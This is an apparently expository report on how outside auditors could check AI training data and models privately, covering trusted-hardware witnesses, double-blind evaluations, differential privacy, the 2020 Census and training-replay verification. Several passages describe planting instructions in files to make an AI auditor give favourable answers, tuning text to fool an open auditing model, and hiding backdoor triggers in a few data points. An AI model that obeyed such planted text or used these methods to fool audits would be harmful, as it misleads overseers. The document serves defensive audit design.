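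An AI developer could keep a similar log of audits, which would make refusals and delays visible. The rest of OpenSAFELY would be harder to copy. Doctors record diagnoses with standard codes, so a researcher can define asthma with a published list of codes. No such list exists for flattery, so a program that looks for it has to interpret ordinary language. OpenSAFELY also depends on the two companies that hold the records. As of January 2026, researchers could not use the data held by one of them, Optum, because it had not yet agreed on funding with the health service.

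### A witness that answers true or false

If the task is to interpret text, a language model could do the reading. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, proposed putting one between the data's owner and an outsider with questions about the data. The model can read the private files, but it can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Rowstron calls it the Auditor, but "witness" is a clearer name because the outsider chooses the questions.

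The witness runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer chip that even the computer's owner cannot look into or alter. To prove which program is running there, the chip produces a signature:

σ = Sign(Hash(program), nonce)

The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The nonce is a fresh random number from the person checking, which prevents the owner from replaying an old signature. The chip signs both with a secret key that its manufacturer vouches for.

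An audit then proceeds as follows:

1. The owner sets limits, such as 40 questions in total and 50 requests for material per question.
2. The owner gives the witness a fingerprint of every file, so that no file can change unnoticed during the audit.
3. A second language model, working for the outsider, breaks a broad question into simple ones. "Does this code do what the paper describes?" might become a series of questions about its parts.
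4. The witness searches and reads the owner's files, then gives one of its four answers.
5. Both sides sign a running fingerprint of everything the witness asked for and received. The outsider gets a signed certificate for each answer. Only the owner can decrypt the witness's full reasoning.

The limit on questions prevents an outsider from reconstructing the files one answer at a time. Each answer is one of four options, so it reveals at most two bits. 40 questions can therefore reveal at most 80 bits, far too little to copy a document.

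Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. Audits took between 20 and 85 minutes. Given the right paper, the system reported that the code fully implemented it in 18 cases, and Rowstron judged the system's answers in the other three to be correct. Given a randomly chosen wrong paper, it returned "no" all 21 times.

The system was less consistent when asked to judge whether the code was complete, how good it was and whether its cryptography was correct. Those answers shouldn't depend on which paper the outsider supplies, but the published tables show that 18 of 63 changed when the paper did. For one project, the system reported that the code was complete, but a separate coding tool with full access reported that the files were empty skeletons. That tool agreed with the system on most questions, but both used Gemini 3 Pro, so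 they could make the same mistakes.

The prototype didn't provide the privacy it was designed for. Rowstron's computer lacked the necessary hardware, so the prototype only simulated the protected environment, and the witness sent what it read to Google's model over the internet. Rowstron expects protected versions of the leading models to solve this.

A dishonest owner could also plant instructions in the files for the witness to give a favourable answer. Rowstron doesn't try to block this, but the signed record would preserve the evidence, which might deter a company that fears a lawsuit. The record would be less useful to an outsider who never becomes suspicious, because the owner holds the key to the full log.

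Nobody has tried the system on training data. The largest project in the test was about 25 megabytes, while Olmo 3's post-training data is 180 gigabytes. A witness with 50 requests per question could read only a tiny part of that, and would depend on the owner's search tool to find the right part. The witness could help with a question such as "Do the raters' instructions tell them to prefer warm answers?" But the auditor would still need a program that goes through every pair to count how often flattering answers won.

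### What an auditor can learn about a feature without reading

Much of the work on the "praise for the user" feature produces only numbers, so a developer could run it without showing the auditor any text:

| Task | What leaves the developer's systems | Does anyone have to read examples? |
|---|---|---|
| Count how often the feature responds in each dataset | Counts | No |
| Compare preferred answers with rejected ones | Two rates | No |
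| Score an existing label | A score | A model does |
| Choose between several proposed labels | A score for each | A model does |
| Write a new label | A phrase | A person or a model does |
| Explain why a label failed | Excerpts or a description | A person or a model does |

These tasks need the model's weights as well as the data, so the developer would have to run the model with the auditor's sparse autoencoder attached. There is some evidence that this is practical in protected hardware. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank where Tlaie works, used such hardware to record the internal activity of GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that the hardware protection made the recording about a third slower. That slowdown seems tolerable for an audit, though their company, Tinfoil,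 sells the platform that Pour Demain used.

Suppose the label "praise for the user" has a detection score of 0.90 on public chat logs but 0.60 on the developer's preference data. The auditor then knows that the label fails on the hidden text, an error that a proxy corpus can't reveal. But the auditor still doesn't know what to replace the label with.

The auditor could guess at 50 alternative labels, such as "compliment followed by a restated question", and have the developer's system score them all. This would probably work for a feature that responds to a familiar pattern, but not for the features where the real data matters most, such as one that responds to a hidden trigger phrase, because the auditor would have no reason to think of the right label.

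Alternatively, a model could read the top-activating examples and write the label. Models already write nearly all labels when researchers have millions of features to name. In ordinary research, though, anyone who doubts a label can look up the examples. Kim and colleagues found that scores are a weak substitute for that check.

A label can also leak private text. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a label of 20 tokens can carry about 330 bits, which is four times the limit for a whole session of Agentic Witnessing and enough for a name and a telephone number. Duddu and He (2026) show in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* that running a model in protected hardware doesn't prevent this, because the model can still repeat or paraphrase what it has read. They trained a model to resist repeating sensitive passages and added a monitor that rewords any answer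 that reveals them. In their tests this nearly eliminated leaks, and the model's scores on other tasks fell by less than six percentage points. If the rewording removes a label's most specific word, however, the label may be too vague for an auditor to use.

### Trusting the reader

An auditor who accepts a label from a hidden reader has to trust the chip and its manufacturer. Duddu and He leave out attacks that infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use, which have succeeded against protected hardware. Purely cryptographic methods would avoid relying on the chip, but they can take hundreds of seconds to produce a single token.

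The auditor must also trust the model's judgement, and the developer should not supply the model. *Auditor in a box* describes a prototype of a similar system, which uses an open model that both sides can examine. The two sides sign a plan that fixes the model, its instructions and what may leave the box, which could be a single yes or no. If the model wrongly flags a problem, the developer can appeal by submitting further evidence to the box.

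If the model is open, a dishonest developer can practise on its own copy until it finds planted text that reliably fools the model. *Auditor in a box* suggests choosing at random among several models at the last moment, and letting each side add a secret filter to detect such text. Training data could also mislead the model even if the developer is honest, because web pages now contain plenty of text written to manipulate AI systems.

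The auditor can test much of this in advance. The same model, with the same instructions, could label features using Olmo 3's public data, where people can read every example and judge the labels. The auditor could also add manipulative passages to that data to see whether they change the labels. For the commercial model, a person whom both sides trust could read the examples for perhaps 50 features in a secure room and report how many labels were right. A human would again have to read restricted data, but only a small sample.

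A box can run only the checks that someone has thought of, so *Auditor in a box* recommends that human auditors return regularly to look for new things to check and to confirm that the developer still connects the box to its real systems. Protected hardware can show that the agreed program ran, but proving that the program's input was the model's actual training data takes further cryptographic work.

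### Who sees the questions?

Under the basic PySyft procedure for remote execution, the developer reads every question before it runs. It can reject awkward questions, delay approving them while it prepares a response, or train the model on them. Microsoft doesn't have this power over the newspapers' inspectors, who can type their searches without anyone watching. Beers and Toner point out that in every use of PySyft up to 2025, the company could veto any question. They suggest that legislation could require companies to accept important research they would prefer to refuse.

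Several projects have tried to hide the auditor's material from the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that both sides need protection, and that existing methods protected evaluators particularly poorly. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small trial that Anthropic, the UK's AI Safety Institute and OpenMined held in 2024. They put the model and the test questions into protected hardware, and both sides approved the code in advance. They used an old public model, GPT-2, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so no real secrets were at stake. The process took 28 minutes, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took just over one minute, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

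Google DeepMind repeated the exercise with real secrets in 2026, using its model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that two outside evaluators, AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, tested the model with unpublished prompts. They couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares hiding the prompts to keeping exam questions from a student. The test ran on Google's cloud, according to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), so the evaluators had to rely on the hardware to keep their prompts from the company that operated it.

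These trials tested models, not training data, but the same arrangement could hide an auditor's searches from the developer. The developer would inspect a general program that counts matches or scores labels, and the auditor would add the search terms or labels in encrypted form. Goodfire, for instance, could have traced Olmo 3's fan fiction habit from one dataset to another without revealing what it was looking for. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a protocol in which the auditor also sends its code encrypted and only one combined result comes out.

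A developer that can't see the questions has good reason to restrict the answers, because a malicious auditor could search for a named person's conversations or use repeated counts to work out a rival's data recipe. The two sides could agree to withhold any count below, say, 20, limit the number of searches, and perhaps add random noise to the results. A minimum count would barely affect the flattery audit, where the counts are in the thousands, but it would hide a trigger phrase that occurs only ten times.

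Keeping the auditor's questions secret also conflicts with OpenSAFELY's public logs. Delaying publication of the searches would resolve most of the conflict. The log could show immediately that an audit had taken place, and the auditor could publish its searches with its report. By then the developer could no longer tailor the data to the searches, and outsiders could judge whether the auditor had asked sensible questions.

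## What would differential privacy protect, and what evidence would it cost?

Even if small counts are withheld, someone can learn about one person by subtracting one large count from another. Suppose the "praise for the user" feature responds in 4,312 of a developer's stored conversations. A second search that leaves out one named customer finds 4,309. Both counts are far above any sensible minimum, but the difference shows that the feature responded in three of that customer's conversations. *Differential Privacy* (2024), a textbook chapter, argues that any method that always gives exact answers has this weakness, so reliable protection requires some randomness.

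Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change a published result. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues introduced it in 2006. A method of publishing results can meet this standard, usually by adding random noise.

### The definition and the budget

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S:

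Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record cannot make any result more than e^ε times as likely, where ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. With ε = 0.1, a result can become at most 10.5 per cent more likely. With ε = 1 it can become at most 2.7 times as likely, and with ε = 10 about 22,000 times, which is very weak protection. The limit holds whatever else a snooper knows and however much computing power they have.

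The guarantee covers only what someone's own record adds to the results. In the textbook chapter's example, a smoker joins a medical study in the 1950s. The study finds that smoking causes cancer, and his insurer raises his premium. This isn't a breach under differential privacy, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without him. An audit could likewise protect each rater's privacy while reporting that raters rewarded flattery.

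For counts, the usual method is the Laplace mechanism. The data holder first works out the sensitivity, Δ, which is the most that one record can change the result. For a count of documents, Δ is 1. The data holder then adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away equally on both sides:

published count = true count + noise

probability density of noise x = (1/2b) × e^(−|x|/b), where b = Δ/ε

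Removing a document moves the peak of this curve by at most Δ. Lecture slides from Boston University show that the heights of the old and new curves then differ at every point by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The noise is within about 3*b* of zero 95 per cent of the time.

Privacy budgets add up under a rule called composition, so two results published at ε = 0.1 use 0.2 between them. An auditor who requested the same count 100 times at ε = 0.1 and averaged the answers would cut the typical error to a tenth, but would use a budget of 10. The developer therefore sets a total budget and stops answering once the auditor has used it. Rounding or graphing a published result uses none of the budget, but every follow-up question uses some, and tracing a habit from one dataset to another takes many questions. All auditors of the same data have to share one total, because they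 could pool their results.

### One feature, then fifty thousand

Suppose the developer publishes the number of documents that activate "praise for the user", with ε = 0.1. The noise scale *b* is 1/0.1 = 10, so the published count will usually fall within 30 of the truth:

| True count | Published count, 95% of the time | Largest error in that range |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 to 70 | 75% |
| 40,000 | 39,970 to 40,030 | Less than 0.1% |

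The larger count is practically exact. The smaller one is rough but still useful, because the chance that noise would raise a true count of zero to a published count of at least 40 is below 1 per cent. A trigger phrase in ten documents is harder to detect, because noise would raise a true count of zero to at least ten about 18 per cent of the time.

Differential privacy would barely change the answer to the question about ratings. If flattering answers won 3,200 of 4,000 comparisons, and the total is already public, the noisy count puts their share between 79 and 81 per cent. Checking a label would also lose little accuracy. If the developer scores a label on 10,000 passages from different documents, one passage can change the score by only 0.0001. The noise would usually be smaller than 0.003, so an auditor could easily tell a score of 0.90 from one of 0.60.

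An auditor who doesn't yet know which feature matters would want counts for all of them, say 50,000. One document can activate many features, so the sensitivity is now the total change that one document can cause across all the counts. In the autoencoders of Gerasimov and colleagues, 64 features are active at each token, so a document of 500 tokens could activate thousands. If a long document could activate all 50,000, *b* would be 50,000/0.1 = 500,000.

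The developer can reduce the noise by capping how many features each document may affect:

| Cap on features per document | Noise scale *b* | Usual error in each count | True count of 40 | True count of 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | Up to 300 | Lost | Within 1% |
| 100 | 1,000 | Up to 3,000 | Lost | Within 8% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | Up to 30,000 | Lost | Within 75% |
| None | 500,000 | Up to 1.5 million | Lost | Lost |

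These figures make the method look better than it is, because a cap also lowers the counts. If a typical document activates 2,000 features and the program keeps 100 of them at random, it will record praise in only one in twenty of the documents that contain it. A true count of 40,000 would shrink to about 2,000, which is less than the usual error. Raising the cap doesn't help, because the recorded count and the noise grow by the same factor.

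A looser version of the definition helps. It adds a tiny number, δ, to the right-hand side of the inequality, which roughly means that the limit may fail with probability δ. The developer can then use noise from a bell curve, which grows only with the square root of the cap. With δ at one in a billion and a cap of 2,000, the usual error is about 5,700. The auditor would know the count of 40,000 to within about 14 per cent, but would still learn nothing about the count of 40.

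An auditor searching for something unusual would also find many false leads. With Laplace noise and a cap of 100, about 1,250 of the 50,000 published counts would be at least 3,000 too high by chance. A feature that really responds to a rare trigger phrase would be impossible to pick out among them.

Differential privacy therefore preserves common patterns but hides most rare ones. This is a serious loss, because the real training data helps most with naming features when the text is rare. The protection can't be relaxed just for a suspicious phrase in ten documents, because differential privacy doesn't distinguish them from ten documents about a private person.

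An auditor can recover some rare patterns if they know what to look for. Goodfire's groups of preference pairs, for example, often held only about 260 pairs. Each pair belongs to only one group, so removing a pair changes only one group's count. The developer could therefore publish how many pairs the flattering response won in every group under a single privacy budget of 0.1, with a usual error of 30. A group in which flattery won 200 times out of 260 would stand out. The auditor would need to have chosen flattery beforehand, perhaps after testing the model on public prompts, and would need a way to group the pairs without revealing private text.

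### A document, a person or a publisher

The definition protects one record, and the developer decides what a record is. If a person wrote *k* of the documents, a method that protects each document with budget ε protects that person only with budget *k*ε. Boston University teaches this rule, called group privacy, as one of the basic properties of the definition. It matters a great deal for text:

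| Who needs protection | Documents | Budget in effect, if the noise protects one document at 0.1 | Usual error, if the noise protects all of them at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author of one web page | 1 | 0.1 | 30 |
| A person with 50 forum posts | 50 | 5 | 1,500 |
| A newspaper with 10,000 articles | 10,000 | 1,000 | 300,000 |

A privacy budget of 5 allows some results to become 148 times as likely, and a budget of 1,000 provides no protection. But noise strong enough to hide the newspaper's whole archive would obscure even the count of 40,000.

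Near-duplicates cause the same problem but are harder to notice. Suppose someone's post about their illness appears on 30 websites with slightly different headers. Removing one copy leaves 29, so the developer can truthfully promise that no single record matters much while still revealing a good deal about the post. With a privacy budget of 0.1 per record, the effective budget for the post is 3. Removing duplicates before counting would help, but near-copies are hard to find in trillions of words, and removing them would hide how often the model saw a text, which an auditor may want to know. People also appear in documents that others wrote, and the developer has no list of who is mentioned where.

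The method is better suited to chats and ratings, which developers can usually group by account. A claim that a result is differentially private means little without the value of ε and the unit of protection. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) is a US government guide to judging such claims. The developer usually sees the true count and adds the noise itself, so an auditor would want proof that the noise was random.

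### The 2020 Census

The largest test of differential privacy on public statistics began when the US Census Bureau simulated an attack on its own published data. The bureau had released more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 Census. To protect the people counted, it had relied mainly on swapping some households' records between areas and then combining the records into tables. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) tested whether anyone could work backwards from the tables to individual people.

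The researchers used 34 of the 180 sets of tables and looked for lists of individuals that would produce exactly the published numbers. This is sometimes simple. If a census block, the smallest area the bureau uses, has one Black resident, its table of Black residents by sex and age describes that person. Once the researchers grouped ages into ranges, only one list fitted the tables in 70 per cent of blocks. Those blocks held 97 million people, about a third of the population. For these blocks, an attacker could know from public data alone that the reconstruction matched the bureau's internal file.

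The reconstructed records had no names, so the researchers attached names by matching block, sex and age against other databases, including some that companies sold around 2010. The people most at risk were those whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one in their block, because anyone who simply guessed the most common one would always be wrong about them. Within the fully reconstructed blocks, an attacker could infer race and ethnicity for 3.4 million such people with 95 per cent accuracy.

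For the 2020 census, the bureau switched to differential privacy. It left the state population totals exact and added noise to the detailed figures used to draw voting districts. In June 2021 it set the privacy budget for those figures at 19.61, with 17.14 for data on people and the rest for housing. A budget of 17.14 allows one person's data to make a result up to about 28 million times as likely. That is a worst case, since the bureau divided the budget among many tables and levels of geography, but 17.14 is still far above the 0.1 in the feature example. The bureau chose a large budget because people needed accurate figures for small places.

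For places with at least 500 people, the bureau aimed to keep the largest racial or ethnic group's share in the voting data within five percentage points of the counted share at least 95 per cent of the time. Figures for single blocks could be much further off. Some blocks appeared to have children but no adults, and the bureau advised people to combine blocks before using the data.

Critics disputed the reason for the noise and objected to its effects. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, disputed an earlier claim that the bureau could re-identify 179 million people. He argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each assigning different identities. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, who study population data, argued that the reconstruction attack did no better than guessing. Abowd and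 colleagues replied that Ruggles and Van Riper let one record match many others, which inflates the success rate of guessing.

The 2023 results resolve Muralidhar's objection for the 97 million people in blocks where only one reconstruction fits, but don't establish the same certainty for everyone else. The researchers also had a stake in the outcome. John Abowd had led the change to differential privacy as the bureau's chief scientist, and several co-authors worked there. They conclude that stronger swapping or withholding more data would have either failed to protect people or left the figures unfit for drawing districts.

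The political dispute lasted longer. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that Alabama's Republican officials sued to block the new system, but the case was dropped and states drew their districts with the noisy data. America First Legal, which presidential adviser Stephen Miller co-founded, sued in 2025. Judges ruled that it was too late to challenge the noise, and the group refiled its case against another technique.

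The Department of Commerce banned noise in June 2026, and the Census Bureau has since said that its earlier approach led to concerns about accuracy and trust. *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026), from the Census Project, reports that the bureau thinks the ban also covers swapping, so it can't simply return to its 2010 methods. The Tax Policy Center says the ban moves protection closer to the standards of the 1980 Census. Abowd told NPR that making the data coarser is "guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically", and that most mapmakers would probably find the result unusable.

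How much data will disappear is uncertain. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* reports that officials confirmed at an August conference that whole datasets would go. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) describes the same session but says the bureau is discontinuing no products. The first results under the new policy from the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey, came out on 29 October (Census State Data Centers, 2026). The Census Bureau (2026) expects to publish the survey's five-year estimates in January 2027 and plans to release trial data for the 2030 Census in mid-2027.

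One official at the August session said that small groups have been the hardest to protect and "the ones who get hurt the most by disclosure avoidance". The same is true of rare patterns in training data. But an audit that publishes a few hundred counts gives a snooper far less information than 150 billion census statistics do. Rounding and minimum counts may be enough for a short audit in which a person checks the results. A remote system that answers thousands of questions from many auditors is much more like a census and needs a privacy budget more.

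### Noisy statistics in fairness audits

In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) of the University of Oxford simulated audits of two prediction models to test what an auditor loses when a data holder protects its data. One model predicted whether people released on parole in Georgia would reoffend within three years, using 25,835 records. The other predicted whether people on low incomes in New York had public health insurance, using 221,702 records. The auditor had to find out whether each model treated racial groups differently.

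They trained each model on 70 per cent of the records and audited it on the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits. In one set-up, the auditor received only tables of right and wrong predictions for each group, with Laplace noise at budgets from 0.01 to 10. The researchers then checked how often the noisy estimates fell within the 95 per cent range from an audit with full data. For versions of the models that they had altered to show large racial gaps, the results were:

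| Records behind the tables | Estimates in range, ε = 0.05 | Estimates in range, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance, 66,525 | 73% | 100% |
| Insurance, 5,000 | 10% | 46% |
| Insurance, 1,000 | 4% | 20% |
| Parole, 7,750 | 63% | 100% |
| Parole, 5,000 | 45% | 99% |
| Parole, 1,000 | 12% | 52% |

Much of the inaccuracy in the smaller samples comes from their size, since about 2,000 insurance records with no added noise also scored only 20 per cent. An estimate outside the range can still show correctly whether a gap exists and whom it harms. Zaccour and colleagues found that, even with 1,000 records, a budget of 0.5 or more was very unlikely to mislead an auditor on either question.

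Synthetic data, which a program generates to imitate the statistical patterns of real records, did much worse. One of the four generators, PrivBayes, made the models look fair whether the real gap was large or small. The other three captured some of the difference but understated it. Auditors can use synthetic data to test code, but they shouldn't draw conclusions from it.

Holding back details of individual records was also risky, because removing one important variable before the auditor queried the model could hide a large gap. *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), a summary for general readers, recommends publishing aggregate statistics as a minimum and also giving auditors secure access to real, detailed records.

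The study supports using noise for the flattery count, which compares a few large totals much as the study did. It provides little evidence about whether noise would work for a search through 50,000 features, because the researchers chose one of the simplest tasks in auditing. Their task had two groups and a yes-or-no prediction, and the auditor knew in advance what to measure.

### Can copyright be treated as a privacy problem?

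Adding noise to a count protects an author's privacy, but it doesn't give anyone permission to quote the author. Quoting a distinctive paragraph from a private document can't satisfy differential privacy, because removing that document would cut the chance of the paragraph appearing in the audit report to almost zero, and no useful value of ε allows such a change. An auditor who wants to show readers the top-activating examples for "praise for the user" therefore has to rely on consent or the law on quotation. The developer also can't justify the copying behind a count by adding noise, because the program has already copied and searched the documents by then.

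Scholars have nevertheless asked whether a similar guarantee could keep a model from infringing copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a standard called near access-freeness. It compares a model *p* with a "safe" model that never had access to a copyrighted work *c*. In its strictest form, for every prompt *x* and every output *y*:

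p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_c(y | x)

If *k* is small and the safe model would almost never write a page of a certain novel, the real model will almost never write it either. Near access-freeness resembles differential privacy, with *k* in place of ε, but it is looser. It limits only what the model produces, while differential privacy limits how much one record can change the whole trained model. Vyas and colleagues also point out that leaking a few bits about a person can be a serious breach of privacy. Those bits could reveal a diagnosis, for example, whereas a few bits of a novel are not a copy of it.

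In *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) argue that neither standard matches copyright law. Copyright leaves facts and ideas free to use, and it allows some copying for purposes such as criticism. A mathematical limit on a work's influence applies equally to borrowed ideas and borrowed sentences, so it may restrict lawful uses. Meeting the limit also doesn't settle whether a court would find infringement.

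*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) argues that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still let users extract text word for word. The paper proposes a different test, based on whether a careful user would have been likely to copy the work without any access to it. It proves that differential privacy meets this test, but only if the training data doesn't contain several items derived from the same copyrighted work. Web text is full of such near-duplicates, which weaken the protection for copyright as they do for privacy.

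Differential privacy also creates a conflict over credit. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* describes work by Livni, Moran and colleagues on when an algorithm should credit its sources. Under their definition, a differentially private algorithm never has to credit a source, because no single source affects its output enough. A novelist might object to that, especially if the model learned a little from each of a million novels.

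A person whose medical history is in the training data usually wants that fact hidden, but a newspaper whose archive is there may want an auditor to confirm it. Differential privacy with enough noise to protect the whole archive would prevent the auditor from doing so.

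## How can an auditor know that the data shown is the data the model was trained on?

Locked rooms, remote execution and noisy counts all depend on the developer providing the right files. A developer could leave out an embarrassing file or show the auditor a cleaned version. In the audit of the flattering assistant, relabelling 1,200 of the 4,000 relevant pairs would lower flattery's win rate from 80 per cent to 50 per cent, which would show no preference for flattery.

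An honest developer might also fail to produce the right data. Training software filters, deduplicates and shuffles text before it reaches the model, often without saving the result. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary data-loading software changes the order of the text when the number of processors changes. Staff delete old files, and courts sometimes order developers to destroy them.

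An auditor would want evidence for three separate claims:

- *Existence*: this exact dataset existed on a certain date, and nobody has changed it since.
- *Use*: the developer trained this model on it.
- *Completeness*: the developer trained the model on nothing else.

Evidence that data existed can be mistaken for evidence that a model was trained on it. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), for example, describes a ledger that lists the documents used at each training step and links the entries so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. The paper acknowledges that an intact ledger doesn't show that the training happened as recorded.

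### Fixing the dataset before training

A developer can establish that a dataset exists with a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the dataset's contents without revealing them. The fingerprint is a hash, as in Agentic Witnessing. A hash function turns any file into a string of typically 32 bytes, and finding two files with the same string is practically impossible.

To let an auditor check single records later, the developer arranges the hashes in a tree. With four preference pairs, the calculation is:

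h₁ = H(pair 1), h₂ = H(pair 2), h₃ = H(pair 3), h₄ = H(pair 4)

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The developer publishes the root before training, or deposits it with someone who records the date. If the auditor later asks for pair 3, the developer hands over the pair along with h₄ and h₁₂. The auditor hashes the pair, combines the result with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combines that with h₁₂. If the final hash matches the root, pair 3 is unchanged, and the auditor has learned nothing about the other pairs. A tree for 150,000 pairs has 18 levels, so each pair comes with 18 hashes, or 576 bytes. The developer should also mix a secret random number into each record's hash, because otherwise someone could guess a short record and check the guess against the hash.

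An auditor who has all the files can recompute the root and detect even a single altered character. Sampling is useful when the developer runs the searches on its own copy and shows the auditor only a few records. The auditor must choose the sample after the developer has fixed the root. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) suggests basing the choice on a random number that a public service releases after the root is fixed, so that neither side can influence it.

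If a share *p* of the records in the developer's working copy differs from the committed ones, a random sample of *n* records includes at least one of them with a probability of about 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 150,000 pairs, the chances are:

| Altered pairs | Sample of 100 | Sample of 1,000 | Sample of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 (10%) | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,500 (1%) | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
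| 150 (0.1%) | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 (0.007%) | 0.7% | 6% | 50% |

An auditor who checked a sample of 300 pairs would have a 91 per cent chance of catching a developer that had relabelled 1,200 pairs to hide the flattery. If the developer had altered only ten pairs, a sample that size would nearly always miss them. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding any, the auditor would have to open about 39,000 pairs, a quarter of the dataset. Such small changes matter because, as Donaghy and colleagues note, a few data points can be enough to plant a hidden trigger.

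A commitment fixes the files only from the moment it is made. A developer could remove the awkward pairs before computing the root, or commit to one dataset and train on another. If the model already exists, a commitment made today cannot show whether the files were changed after training.

### Replaying the training

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, gave the first full statement of what it would take to establish use. The developer hands over a transcript: the dataset, the order in which the model saw it, the code and settings, and checkpoints saved during training. A good test should nearly always accept an honest transcript and nearly always reject one with a false dataset. They proposed three checks:

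1. The developer hashes every data point, combines the hashes with a short number of its own, and uses the result as the random seed for both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of the dataset would produce a completely different order. This prevents a developer from starting close to the finished weights, or from inventing a second dataset afterwards that would lead to them.
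2. The verifier measures how well each checkpoint has memorised a data point *d*, using M = (average loss on text held out of training) − (loss on *d*). M jumps just after the model has trained on *d* and then fades. The verifier tests 1 per cent of the data to see whether the jumps come where the transcript puts them.
3. For a few segments, the verifier loads a checkpoint, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

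The comparison in the third check uses the formula:

error = ‖Ŵ − W₁‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖)

W₀ and W₁ are the developer's two checkpoints, Ŵ is the verifier's result, and the bars denote distance. The error is the distance between the developer's result and the verifier's, divided by how far the weights moved.

Choi and colleagues tested their checks by trying to cheat them, using GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights. They joined two unrelated training runs, invented checkpoints to smooth over the join, and left out data they claimed to have used. The memorisation test detected all three. Undeclared additions were harder to find, because a verifier can't test for documents they don't know about. When the researchers added 5 per cent more data, all of it computer code, to one segment of the training run, the memorisation test did not detect it. However, the weights moved unusually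 far in that segment, and replaying it confirmed the problem.

The method could not rule out a modest addition of data confined to a few training segments, a planted backdoor, or a small direct edit to the weights. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which could include the stage in which an assistant learned to flatter, because nobody can hash a model's attempts before the model makes them. The verifier sees everything, including the weights, so the method needs a secure environment.

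Replay has another weakness: even honest runs don't normally match exactly. Computers round after every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips add in different orders. A verifier has to allow for small differences, and a developer might be able to cheat within that allowance. Donaghy and colleagues, who work at the company Gensyn, removed the differences by fixing the order of every sum and every piece of data. Anyone can replay a step of their model's training on a single consumer device and should get exactly the same bits. If volunteers together replayed every step, they would show that the declared data was used and that nothing was left out, since one undeclared document would change the result. Gensyn has published all its data to make this possible. A commercial developer could offer the same replay only inside a secure environment.

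### Recording the training as it happens

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) comes closest to establishing completeness without a full replay. At every training step, its software records fingerprints of the weights, the optimiser's memory of earlier steps and the batch of data, and links each record to the one before. It also replays a random 1 per cent of steps during training. Someone with access to the model and the data can then ask whether the developer used a particular document or left it out.

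The recorder runs on the developer's own machines. Its fast version relies on a deliberately scrambled program that the developer supposedly can't alter or imitate. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption, and a large AI company has the engineers to make a serious attempt at altering or imitating the program.

In their tests, Liu and Sharma spread the undeclared data evenly over the run and caught nearly all amounts large enough to poison a model. A careful cheat would instead concentrate the data in a few steps. Replaying 1 per cent of steps has a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of 300 altered steps, but only a 5 per cent chance of catching any if there are five.

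The verifier also needs to know the starting weights. If the record begins with a pretrained model, it can't show what data was used in pretraining. An auditor could learn that the developer used only the declared ratings in post-training and still not know whether undeclared pretraining text had already taught the model to flatter.

Two systems from 2026 check only fine-tuning. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, designed AFTUNE for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a proprietary model whose weights they never see:

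1. The customer supplies the data, and the company publishes a hash of the original model.
2. The company divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network over a few steps. It sends the customer hashes of the model's state at the edges of each block.
3. After training, the customer picks blocks at random. Protected hardware on the company's premises recomputes them and reports whether they match.

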